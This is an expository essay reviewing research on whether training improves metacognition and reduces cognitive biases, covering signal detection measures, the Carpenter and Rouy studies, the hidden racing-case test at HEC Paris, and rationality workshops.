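The forecasting studies left some doubt about whether training improves discrimination, partly because volunteers chose their own questions and the questions varied widely in difficulty. Laboratory psychologists avoid both problems by assigning a simple task and controlling its difficulty. A participant sees two images for a moment, says which has brighter lines, and rates her confidence from 1 to 4. She does this hundreds of times. The experimenter knows every right answer, and a program makes the images harder to tell apart when she is doing well and easier when she isn't, so she stays at about 75% correct. If her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones better after training than before, the improvement can't be due to a higher share of right answers.

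In 2019, the best-known training study of this kind reported a clear improvement. Three years later, another team reanalysed the data and concluded that participants had mainly changed how they used the rating scale.

### d′, meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

Suppose a participant has to say whether a grid contains more Xs or more Os. She answers "X" for 75% of the grids that do have more Xs, and wrongly for 25% of those that have more Os. *Signal detection theory*, the standard model of such choices, assumes that each glance gives her a noisy impression somewhere on a line from "clearly O" to "clearly X". She answers according to which side of a cut-off the impression falls on. Her sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of grid, in SDs of the noise:

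$$d' = z(0.75) - z(0.25) = 0.674 - (-0.674) \approx 1.35$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.75) is the point with 75% of the area under the curve to its left. Someone who only guesses has a d′ of 0.

The same impression can guide her confidence, because impressions far from the cut-off are more often right. Imagine an ideal rater with a d′ of 1.35 who says "sure" whenever her impression lies far enough from the cut-off. If she says it after 50% of her right answers, the model implies that she will say it after only 19% of her wrong ones. A real participant might say it after 50% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. An ideal rater would produce that pattern if her d′ were only 0.84, which corresponds to about 66% correct. This lower figure is the participant's *meta-d′*, and dividing it by her d′ gives her *metacognitive efficiency*:

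$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{0.84}{1.35} \approx 0.62$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that her confidence made full use of the information behind her choices.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ corrects for how easy the task is. On easier grids, where the same woman is right 84% of the time, her d′ would be about 2. If her efficiency stayed at 0.62, her meta-d′ would rise to about 1.24.

Rahnev checked this on existing data in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025). Between hard and easy trials, meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 SD on average, while the ratio fell by about 0.2, so the correction is good but imperfect. Guggenmos analysed data from 6,912 people in *Measuring metacognitive performance* and found no measure wholly independent of task performance. The ratio also becomes unstable on very hard tasks, because its denominator is then close to zero.

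### Eight sessions of points for good confidence ratings

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, recruited people online for ten sessions. In the first and last sessions, everyone did four tasks without feedback. In two tasks they judged brightness, and in the other two they picked out the image they had seen before. Each kind of task had one version with abstract shapes and one with words.

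The eight sessions in between, 2,160 trials in total, covered only brightness, and each person saw only shapes or only words. After every 27 trials, participants saw how many points they had earned. The 29 people in the experimental group earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy. The other 32, an active comparison group, earned points for judging fainter differences in brightness.

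The experimental group's points came from a quadratic score, which is one minus the Brier penalty. The researchers treated a rating *c* as a probability *p* of being right, with *x* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$p = \frac{c-1}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = 1-(x-p)^2$$

They also told participants that anyone who outscored a randomly chosen person in a session would get a bonus. They actually gave out the bonuses more or less at random, so that both groups earned about the same and had the same financial motive.

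Calibration, as measured by the average quadratic score, improved markedly in the experimental group and got slightly worse in the comparison group. The improvement was about as large for untrained images as for trained ones, and for memory as for brightness. Efficiency also rose in the experimental group (p = 0.015), and the change differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.011). This gain extended to the untrained images, but it is unclear whether it extended to memory, because the data fitted either answer about equally well. Efficiency on the memory tasks started high, which left less room for improvement.

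The calibration results are therefore the main support for the phrase "domain-general" in the paper's title. If training had strengthened one general ability, the people whose calibration improved most on brightness should also have improved most on memory. Carpenter and colleagues found no sign of this, but with 29 people they might well have missed it.

### The jump before the second session's first feedback

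In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) used the original data to examine when the change happened. Between the first and second sessions, efficiency rose significantly more in the experimental group than in the comparison group. From the second session to either the ninth or the tenth, the changes in the two groups did not differ significantly. The eight training sessions had apparently added little to whatever happened at the start of the first one.

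Average confidence changed even more abruptly. It jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second, and only in the experimental group. Participants had not yet received any of the feedback that came every 27 trials, but they had just read the new instructions and completed 18 demonstration and practice trials that showed how points depended on confidence.

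Money was one of two things that had changed for the experimental group since the first session, which offered no reward for good ratings. Earlier research had found that the prospect of a gain makes people more confident whether or not they are more accurate. The comparison group could also earn bonuses, so money in general can't explain a difference between the groups. But only the experimental group's pay depended on its confidence ratings.

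The meaning of the ratings also changed. In the first session, 1 stood for "very low confidence", so a sensible person would use it for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right. During training, the scoring rule treated 1 as certainty of being *wrong*. The table shows the score for each rating under that rule and under the rule that Rouy and colleagues later used in their own experiment.

| Rating | Chance of being right, 2019 rule | Score if right / wrong | Chance of being right, 2022 rule | Score if right / wrong |
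|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 / 1 | 50% | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.56 / 0.89 | 67% | 0.89 / 0.56 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.89 / 0.56 | 83% | 0.97 / 0.31 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 / 0 | 100% | 1 / 0 |

Under the 2019 rule, a person who rates a pure guess as 1 scores 0.50 on average, but would average 0.72 by rating it 2 or 3. People rarely feel sure they have just made a mistake on a task like this, so someone who understands the rule will use 3 for most answers and 4 when she is at least 83% sure, and she can do this from the first trial.

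Participants can raise their calibration score just by giving higher confidence ratings. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time but cannot tell which of her answers are right. She averages 0.64 if she rates every answer 2, and 0.81 if she rates every answer 3. Higher ratings will also help her on a memory test where she is right about as often. So the large gain in calibration, and its spread to memory, could have come from a better understanding of the scale. She would still need to learn roughly how often she is right, but that takes far fewer than eight sessions.

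### How a change of scale can raise efficiency

Efficiency is supposed to be immune to this, since rating every answer 3 doesn't show which ones are wrong, but it also depends on how consistently people use the scale. The ideal rater described earlier says "sure" after 50% of her right answers and 19% of her wrong ones. If, on one trial in five, she forgets where she drew the line and tosses a coin, she will say "sure" after 50% of her right answers and 25% of her wrong ones, and her efficiency will drop from 1 to 0.78. If she later finds the scale easier to use, her efficiency will return to 1, though her sense of when she is wrong has not improved.

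Rouy and colleagues suspect something like this. A person who uses all four ratings, from a guess to certainty, has to keep three boundaries steady, while a person who uses only 3 and 4 has to keep just one. They also cite evidence that people are least consistent about the boundaries between high levels of confidence, so merging those levels would remove much of the noise.

Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a general rise in confidence by shifting the ratings from the first session upwards, then recalculated both scores. Calibration improved, as expected, but efficiency fell, so they concluded that a general rise in confidence could not explain their result. This is a reasonable check, but the shifted ratings keep whatever inconsistency the originals had, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when people also become more consistent in their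 ratings.

Rahnev recoded ratings from three other datasets to make the same people look more or less confident. Higher confidence went with slightly higher efficiency, by 0.27 SD on average, though the difference was not significant in any single dataset. A shift up the scale can apparently raise or lower efficiency, depending on how it happens. Neither analysis shows what the 29 people in the original experiment did, and the timing is still the strongest evidence against a training effect.

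That evidence has a weakness too. Carpenter and colleagues report that efficiency rose gradually over the eight sessions, and that its largest changes between sessions tended to come after the jump in confidence. They think people first learned to use higher ratings and then learned which answers deserved them. Finding no significant change among 29 people with noisy scores doesn't rule out a slow improvement. But Rouy and colleagues found the same order in their own participants, whose efficiency did not rise overall, so the order by itself can't be a sign of learning.

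### A replication with 18 people

Rouy and colleagues kept the images, the tasks and the ten sessions in their preregistered replication. They paid for good ratings in every session and used a rule under which a rating of 1 always meant a guess. If training improves metacognition, efficiency should still have risen more between the first and tenth sessions than it did in the comparison group, but it did not. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one, which statisticians usually count as moderate evidence.

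The final sample was only 18 people. Of the 69 who finished at least the first session, 11 dropped out, 19 had technical problems, and the researchers excluded 21 more for reasons such as failing questions that tested their understanding of the task. Stopping there followed the plan, which was to recruit up to 100 people but stop once the evidence reached a set strength in either direction. It did so at the first check, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the size of an effect.

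The researchers also reused the comparison group from 2019 instead of recruiting a new one. Its members had done their first session without feedback or rewards for performance, so the two groups differed in more than the training.

Another problem is that the new participants had instructions, feedback and rewards for good ratings from the beginning of the first session, so anything they learned quickly became part of their starting level. Their efficiency in that session was somewhat higher than the original group's, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Rouy and colleagues acknowledge that the new participants may have had little room left to improve. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether repeated sessions help, but a poor test of whether explaining the scoring rule once does.

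Average confidence was about as high in the replication, where 1 meant a guess, as in the original training sessions, where 1 meant certain error. In both it was higher than in the comparison group. This suggests that people raised their ratings mainly because money depended on them, and less because the numbers had a new meaning. This comparison is exploratory and spans two studies, so Rouy and colleagues advise caution.

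The original team had shared its data and code and discussed the results with the critics. Both sides accept that people changed their ratings quickly, but they disagree about whether anything else improved afterwards. A study with a few hundred people, a new comparison group and the same pay throughout could probably settle that.

### Telling people whether they were right

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran a larger study with simpler feedback. They tested 518 people on the task with grids of Xs and Os. In the first experiment, 443 people did 330 trials in one sitting. About half saw "correct" or "wrong" after each answer and confidence rating, and the rest got no feedback.

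| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| Meta-d′ | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Correlation between a person's d′ and average confidence | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Feedback made no significant difference to d′ or meta-d′, but it did affect the last row, which Haddara and Rahnev use as their measure of calibration. People who were good at the task were somewhat more confident than people who were bad at it, but only when they received feedback. This correlation is a rough measure of calibration, since it would be just as high if everybody were overconfident by the same amount. The ratings had no stated percentages, so the researchers could not check each person's confidence against her accuracy directly.

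Everyone then did a second task without feedback, judging whether a grid held more red or more blue circles. The benefit disappeared, and confidence was unrelated to ability in both groups, even though the new task differed little from the old one except in color. People had apparently learned only how good they were at the task with Xs and Os.

One sitting may be too short to train discrimination, so 75 other people did 500 trials a day for seven days, and the analysis included 60 of them. The groups with and without feedback got better at judging the grids at about the same rate. Meta-d′ was slightly lower with feedback, and the data were nearly nine times as likely if feedback had no benefit as if it had one.

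This isn't a direct test of the 2019 training, because telling people whether they were right differs from scoring their confidence. Participants could in principle use the feedback to judge their own confidence, by noticing that they were often wrong when they felt sure, but 3,500 chances to do so did not help. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback lets people adjust their strategy but does not sharpen their underlying judgement, at least for simple perception.

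### Is the efficiency score good enough to detect a change?

A poor measure could also hide a real gain. Rahnev tested whether 17 measures of metacognition, including efficiency, respond when metacognition changes. In real data, he lowered confidence by one point on some right answers and raised it by one point on some wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as valid measures should. With 400 trials, altering 2% of them lowered the average measure by about one standard deviation (SD) of its ordinary fluctuation, but with 50 trials the drop was only about a third of an SD.

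So the measures work with enough trials, but they are much worse at describing a lasting trait. In the one dataset with testing on several days, efficiency had a test-retest reliability of 0.42 when each day's score came from 400 trials, and 0.23 with 100 trials. A reliability of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same scores. A person's average confidence was much more stable, with a reliability above 0.86 however few trials went into it. How well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones seems to vary from day to day, though it may be only the score that varies.

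Too little data explains some of this. Guggenmos had warned that the usual numbers of trials are too low for acceptable reliability. But Rahnev found that, within a single dataset, scores from odd and even trials agreed well once each used at least 100 trials, so random error on the day is not the whole problem. The 70 people in the several-day dataset may also be unusual, and the figure needs to be replicated.

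A training study can still detect a gain despite low reliability by comparing group averages, because the daily ups and downs largely cancel. Low reliability is a bigger problem when interpreting the scores of individuals, or of groups chosen for their scores. With a reliability of 0.42, people who score one SD below average would appear to gain 0.58 SD at the next test from regression to the mean alone.

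### Other reports of improvement

The research as a whole looks more favorable than these few studies. In *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues pooled 46 articles with 5,618 participants and found an average gain of about 0.6 SD in efficiency and 0.3 SD in uncorrected discrimination. They count the 2019 study among the successes. They also included trials without random assignment and accepted questionnaires as well as behavioural measures. Pooling doesn't remove flaws that the studies share, so if new instructions about a scale can raise efficiency in one experiment, they may have done so in others.

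Meditation may also improve metacognition. Rouy and colleagues cite a two-week course that improved people's judgement of their own memory. Zhai and colleagues mention a nine-month mindfulness programme that had no effect on metacognition in perceptual tasks.

The recent paper *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* does report better metacognition after training, and offers a mechanism. Two groups of 34 people practised reproducing the direction of moving dots for three sessions. On each trial they saw two clouds of dots. One group could choose which cloud to answer for, so it helped to notice which they had seen more clearly. The other group had to answer for whichever cloud the researchers picked.

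Both groups later did better on a similar motion test and judged their own answers more accurately. In the group that could choose, these judgements also tracked a brain signal of the evidence building up before each decision more closely than before, which might reflect a real improvement in monitoring. But because both groups trained, comparing them can't separate the effect of training from the effect of taking the same test twice. Their accuracy on the test also rose, which can raise several of these measures by itself.

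### Better decisions about reminders

Knowing how often you are right is useful, even if that is all you have learned. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested whether it changes what people do. Their participants dragged numbered circles off the screen in order, and had to remember to drag a few of them to a particular edge. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles they got right, or set reminders and earn fewer. Someone who remembers 60% unaided and 100% with reminders should use reminders when each correct circle would still earn more than 6 points. The researchers could therefore work out each person's best strategy from her own accuracy and measure how far she strayed from it.

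Before the main task, half of the 164 people in the first experiment predicted their score in each of five rounds and then learned the result. The others did the same rounds without predictions or feedback. Afterwards, the feedback group misjudged their memory by 16 percentage points on average, against 26 for the others. People without feedback were willing to use reminders at about 5.1 points, when on average they should have waited for an offer of 6.7. People with feedback were willing at 6.3 points, when they should have waited for 7.1. Both groups used reminders too much, but the feedback group came closer to its best strategy.

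The second experiment split 416 people into four groups to find out which part of the training mattered.

| What people did in the five practice rounds | Average error in judging own memory (percentage points) | Average distance from best switching point (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 25.4 | 2.42 |
| Also predicted their score | 28.2 | 2.29 |
| Also learned their actual score | 17.5 | 1.86 |
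| Also saw a statement that they had over- or underestimated | 19.4 | 1.99 |

Predicting their scores did not help people much by itself. They improved when they learned their actual scores, and telling them explicitly whether they had over- or underestimated added nothing further.

These figures ignore the direction of each error. In the preregistered analysis, which kept the direction, feedback made no significant difference to either confidence or reminders. Ngai and Gilbert point out that feedback should make some people more confident and others less, so the changes cancel in a signed average. That is a good reason to ignore direction, though it would be more convincing if they had planned to do so. The effect on reminders was also small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation between the first group and the last.

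The result is harder to explain away than a better calibration score, because people could not improve their choices just by moving their ratings up or down a scale. However, they only had to apply the lesson to the task they had practised. The decision also required only an overall estimate of how much they would remember. Calibration is enough for that, but deciding *which* of tomorrow's errands to write down would require discrimination.

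An earlier version of the experiment improved people's estimates of their memory without changing their use of reminders. That version offered no money for choosing well, whereas the new one paid a bonus to the top half of scorers. Ngai and Gilbert think that without the bonus, many people set reminders to save the effort of remembering, no matter how good they think their memory is.

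## Games that teach people to avoid biases, and an unannounced test

The people who rated their confidence in these experiments always knew that a researcher was scoring them. People get no such warning when they make ordinary decisions, which is a particular problem for courses on *cognitive biases*, or systematic errors in judgement. One of the best known is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. A manager who has studied it might answer every textbook question correctly and still collect reasons for a takeover she has already decided on.

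The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of research on cognitive biases, allowed in a 2018 interview that long training might help people reason when something prompts them to. "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues," he added (quoted in Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, *Rewiring decision-making*, 2024). To test whether training helps without a cue, researchers have to observe a decision that trainees don't connect with their training.

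### A detective game and a video

IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament, also paid for games and videos about biases that affect intelligence analysts. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two pairs, each a game and a video. In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players search for a missing neighbour and face decisions designed to bring out their biases. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, the game shows players how biased their choices were, and they do practice problems. The game took about an hour. The matching video took half an hour and gave definitions, examples and advice, but no practice or feedback.

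In one exercise, a cake turned out well although the baker had used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. The player has to test whether the honey was responsible. The informative test is to replace the honey with sugar and leave everything else the same, although baking another cake with honey is tempting.

The researchers gave people questionnaires before the training, immediately after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased). The second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases, including *anchoring*, relying too much on the first number you hear. Between 192 and 243 people took part at each stage of each experiment.

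| Experiment | Training | Fall in bias score straight after | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| 1 | Video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| 2 | Game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| 2 | Video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

These are large and lasting changes for an hour of training. But everyone either played a game or watched a training video, so the experiments can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a later study by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched an unrelated video. These people were less biased eight weeks later than right after the video. The practice effect was smaller than the effect of the games, but it probably accounts for part of the falls in bias in the table.

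Morewedge and colleagues also gave people a quiz on recognising the biases and telling them apart. In the first experiment, the video raised quiz scores from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised them from 36 to 59. Yet the game reduced biased answers much more than the video did, so a trainer who used the quiz as a proxy would have chosen the less effective training.

The questionnaires varied in how easily a trainee could see the right answer. *Bias blind spot* is the belief that one is less biased than other people. In the questionnaire that measures it, people compare their own bias with the average person's, so anyone who has just had a lesson on the blind spot knows what to say. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute lesson to risk analysts working for a European government's national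 risk assessment and to master's students. Scores for both confirmation bias and blind spot fell in a test straight afterwards, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The two scores were unrelated in both groups, as were the changes in them, so admitting to bias apparently reveals little about how biased a person's other answers are.

The better evidence of learning comes from the questions on confirmation bias. Morewedge and colleagues used six kinds of question, and the game taught three of them. Players also improved on the other three, and eight weeks later they did about equally well on both sets. This is near transfer, and it suggests that they hadn't merely memorised solutions. However, they knew that they were taking a test about bias.

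### The racing case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid their test in ordinary teaching at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered the Terry Hughes game to students in three graduate programmes as free training in managerial decisions. All but two of the 318 students volunteered, and each booked one session within a 20-day period. In one of their regular classes, the students also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the class and the training, and nobody mentioned any connection. Some students had played the game before they received the case and others had not.

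In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team whose engine has sometimes failed. She has to decide whether to race or withdraw, and withdrawing would certainly cost money. The story makes racing look attractive, but the day is cold, and the engine is almost certain to fail at that temperature. To see this, she has to compare a graph of past failures with a separate graph of races without failures.

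Suppose the first graph shows three failures at 12 °C and three at 20 °C, so temperature doesn't seem to matter. If the second graph shows fifteen trouble-free races at 20 °C and none at 12 °C, temperature clearly does matter. A student who already wants to race may stop after the first graph. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Business teachers know this case, "Carter Racing", well, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues used it in their lesson. A case can't serve as a hidden test once people have discussed it in class, so Sellier and colleagues renamed it, changed it so that students couldn't find the solution online, and excluded 26 people who were not certain that it was new to them. Among the remaining 290, 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet had the training chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

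The original abstract reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. This doesn't follow from the results, which give

$$\frac{72.2 - 58.8}{72.2} \approx 0.19$$

The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the website of the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, now gives the figure as 19% instead of 29%. The 29% isn't a reduction in odds either, since the odds of racing fell by 45%. The corrected figure matches the percentages in the original results, so the finding still stands, but the earlier abstract overstated the effect by about half. The 29% figure still appears in the society's news item *Debiasing Your Decisions* and in the researchers' own 2024 article.

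The absolute difference is 13 students in every 100. That would be worthwhile for a 90-minute game, though most trained students still chose to race.

### What the timetable secured

Nearly every student had volunteered for the training, so the study wasn't comparing people who wanted to improve their decisions with people who didn't. The students also didn't know the case was coming, so they couldn't have booked an early session to do well in it. But they picked their own sessions, and those who came early may have been more careful people to begin with. Random assignment would have balanced such differences, apart from chance, even if no one had measured them. Sellier and colleagues could adjust only for what they had recorded, such as grades and work experience. The benefit of training remained after these adjustments.

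The timetable also leaves some trained students without a good comparison group. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so the 57 people who solved the case at least 43 days after training must have been in classes that did it after every session had finished. The only untrained students in those classes were people who had not turned up for training. Leaving out all 22 such people in the study made little difference to the overall result, but it leaves no untrained classmates to compare with the 57.

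This weakens the evidence that the benefit lasted. Of those 57 students, 63.2% chose to race, against 56.8% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days. Sellier and colleagues point out that this difference was not significant. But with so few students, 63.2% isn't clearly different from the untrained group's 72.2% either.

The most convincing comparison is between students who trained just before the case and those who trained just after it. The sizes of these smaller groups can be calculated from the published percentages and test statistics.

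| Time between training and case | Trained students who raced | Untrained students who raced |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 58.8% of 182 | 72.2% of 108 |
| Up to 3 days | 48.0% of 50 | 72.7% of 44 |
| Up to 2 days | 48.0% of 50 | 76.0% of 25 |
| Up to 1 day | 50.0% of 36 | 85.7% of 14 |

If the gap arose because people who book early make better decisions, it should shrink as the dates get closer and the two groups become more alike, but it didn't. The gap appears to grow, but that means little because the last row includes only 14 untrained people and is compatible with a difference of anywhere from 6 to 54 percentage points. The rows also share many of the same students, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. Even so, early booking is probably not the main explanation.

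### The Cognitive Reflection Test

After the case, the students took the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test is meant to measure whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind easily.

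Trained students averaged 2.44 out of 3 and untrained students 2.18, a significant difference. The game may have made the trained students more reflective, or more reflective students may have booked earlier sessions. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no scores for the trained students from before the game.

The CRT is also easy to spoil, because a person who has seen the bat-and-ball puzzle can answer "5 cents" from memory without reflecting. A higher score on a second attempt is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. But the test may still predict how well people reason elsewhere. If the people who remember the answer are mostly those who worked out why 10 cents was wrong, scores could rise and still separate careful thinkers from careless ones. If everyone learned the answers, they would all score 3 and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

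Using new questions prevents people from relying on remembered answers. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online training by Isler and colleagues that raised scores on the CRT-2, a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test with different puzzles. People answered three questions that illustrated three biases, saw the correct answers with explanations, and wrote a summary of what they had learned. But the training ended with an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task, and Kahneman would have expected an improvement under those conditions.

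In the racing case, CRT scores, grades and business-school admissions test scores did not predict which students would make the poor decision to race. The students were all fairly able, which makes such relationships harder to find, and a single yes-or-no decision is a noisy measure. Still, these results give little reason to treat the racing decision as a measure of general reasoning.

### When the cautious answer is the right one

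One case can show that training affected an unprompted decision, but not that people's decisions improved in general. Another weakness of the racing case is that the right answer was also the cautious one. A game full of warnings about mistakes might make people warier, so that they would withdraw more often whatever the graphs showed.

Sellier and colleagues tested whether lower confidence explained the benefit of training. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the benefit remained after adjusting for confidence, though it was only just significant (p = 0.047). This doesn't fully rule out the possibility that training simply made students more cautious, because a person can be quite sure that she doesn't want to take a risk.

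The students' written reasons don't establish whether training reduced their bias or only made them more cautious. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that they had searched less one-sidedly for support. But they did not give significantly more arguments against racing, and they gave no more attention to temperature, on which the solution depends. The coders counted temperature whether a student used it for or against racing, so they could have missed an improvement in how students used it. The students also submitted their reasons together with their decisions, and may have been justifying choices they had already made. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would be more informative. If trained students withdrew from that race more often too, the training had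 probably made them more cautious.

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) included a check of this kind in a study of a university course. The course taught five rules, such as ignoring money one has already spent and can't recover. Students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, then practised recognising harder cases for the rest of the semester. They also learned rhymes such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

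The researchers compared 113 of these students with 284 in other philosophy courses. In one question, Moldova passed a law against crime, and crime fell by 3% over the next two years. Students rated how strong a reason this was to believe the law had worked, from 1 to 7. Low ratings were correct for flawed arguments like this one, but two other questions contained reasonable arguments that deserved at least a 4. The table gives average ratings from the 94 people who also answered new questions 16 months later, 28 of whom had taken the course.

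| Argument | End of course: trained / others | 16 months later: trained / others |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed: treats correlation as causation | 2.32 / 4.26 | 3.39 / 4.98 |
| Flawed: ignores regression to the mean | 2.04 / 4.86 | 3.18 / 4.25 |
| Flawed: counts money or effort already spent | 1.54 / 5.38 | 1.86 / 4.17 |
| Flawed: ignores better alternatives | 2.39 / 5.45 | 2.32 / 4.95 |
| Reasonable: about a cause | 3.79 / 3.86 | 3.68 / 4.17 |
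| Reasonable: about what to do | 6.57 / 6.15 | 5.57 / 6.27 |

The fifth rule, about runs of luck, made no significant difference, probably because most students already rejected the flawed argument before the course.

Trained students were much harder on flawed arguments than on reasonable ones, so they hadn't simply learned to doubt everything. But after 16 months, they also rated the reasonable arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the others did. If the same extra doubt lowered their ratings of flawed arguments, it would explain nearly a third of the gap on causation and about a quarter of the gap on better alternatives. These figures are rough because they come from 28 people. Bishop and colleagues leave open whether the extra doubt is excessive or a healthy humility.

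The course lasted far longer than the game, and its effects were still visible more than a year later. But the follow-up test was not hidden. It had the same format as the earlier tests and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the course, so former students could easily have recognised what it was about. They had also chosen the course themselves, although both groups gave similar answers at the start.

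### Reviews of the wider evidence

Hidden tests are very rare. Korteling and colleagues screened 52 articles on reducing biases, of which 29 were not proper experiments on reducing cognitive biases. From the other 23, they kept the 12 that measured bias at least two weeks after training. Only the racing-case study also tested transfer in the reviewers' strict sense, which required covertly measuring behaviour in a different and realistic setting. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, often to treat the same few biases.

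The reviewers found too little evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions. They suspected that the students in Paris had learned a "trick", looking for contrary evidence when given a hypothesis, but still tended to favour their own beliefs more broadly. They may well be right, but a trick that people use unprompted on a new kind of problem is a good part of what a trainer would want. The reviewers also misread the corrected 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer, and called it low. It is the relative fall in the number who raced, so we can't infer from it how many students reasoned differently.

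Other studies have relied on trainees' own reports of transfer. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* criticises researchers for mostly measuring immediate changes and rarely long-term ones. Korteling and colleagues report that in that study, 58% of people who had practised spotting analogies between statistical problems said four weeks later that the training had changed a decision they made, compared with 32% of those whose lessons only explained the biases. On the tests, the first group showed a slight lasting improvement when the researchers combined the scores for four biases, but none for any single bias.

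A much larger, later review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes the average benefit as small but significant, while the University of Queensland announced in *Change my mind* (2025) that training can reverse "erroneous thinking". The small average is a better guide to what a typical course achieves than the large gains from the Terry Hughes game. But random assignment alone doesn't show that people will use what they learned when they haven't been told they are being tested. The racing case is the best evidence on that question, though in 2024 Sellier and colleagues still described it as a single field experiment that needed repeating in other settings.

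## Rationality workshops and practice on one's own

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a school that taught people to think better could find out whether it was succeeding. He had gained a following online with essays on *rationality*, by which he meant forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that lead to what one wants. Some people who shared his interest later ran workshops, and others tried to train themselves. In both cases, the people doing the training usually also choose how to measure progress, and they want to see improvement.

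### Three levels of test

Yudkowsky's *3 Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009) starts with martial arts. A master who regularly fights the masters of other schools, and doesn't lose too often, can't be a complete fraud. Masters who never fight outsiders have only charisma and good stories to support their reputations, and some come to believe they have magical powers. Yudkowsky calls a realistic contest a *reputational* test. It keeps a school honest, but it doesn't show which of the master's methods work, or whether he was a gifted fighter to begin with.

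Finding out which methods work requires an *experimental* test. A school could randomly assign a hundred students to one method and a hundred to another, then give them all the same standardised test. The test can be quite crude. Yudkowsky's example is asking people how good they feel on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a useful measure of happiness when averaged over a hundred people. If luck typically moves one person's test score by 10 points, it moves the average of a hundred scores by only about 1.

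An *organisational* test has to be good enough for deciding whom to hire or who gets a degree. Averaging no longer helps, because the decision is about one applicant, whose score may still be off by 10 points. Applicants also have a reason to game the test. A hedge fund that wanted to hire the happiest people could hardly choose them by asking how happy they were. Even students in an experiment, who may have nothing to gain from a high score, can learn from a course which answers sound rational.

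Yudkowsky asked his readers for ideas, and several suggested tests that students wouldn't recognise as tests, like a staged street attack on a martial-arts student. The racing case later used the same principle. Another reader proposed that respected members of the community occasionally publish persuasive falsehoods and give points to anyone who caught them. But people would also report honest mistakes and opinions they disagreed with. One suggested remedy was to award 1 point for a correct report and deduct 9 for a wrong one. Reporting would then raise someone's expected score only if they were more than 90% sure, since at 90% the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9).

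### A survey of workshop participants

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation, ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). It taught techniques such as planning for obstacles, or setting a timer and spending five minutes trying to solve a problem. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' survey answers from about a week before the workshop with their answers about a year after it. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year.

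The table shows some of the results. Positive numbers are improvements, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores before the workshop.

| Measure | Change (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often a useful new technique turns up | 0.34 | Yes |
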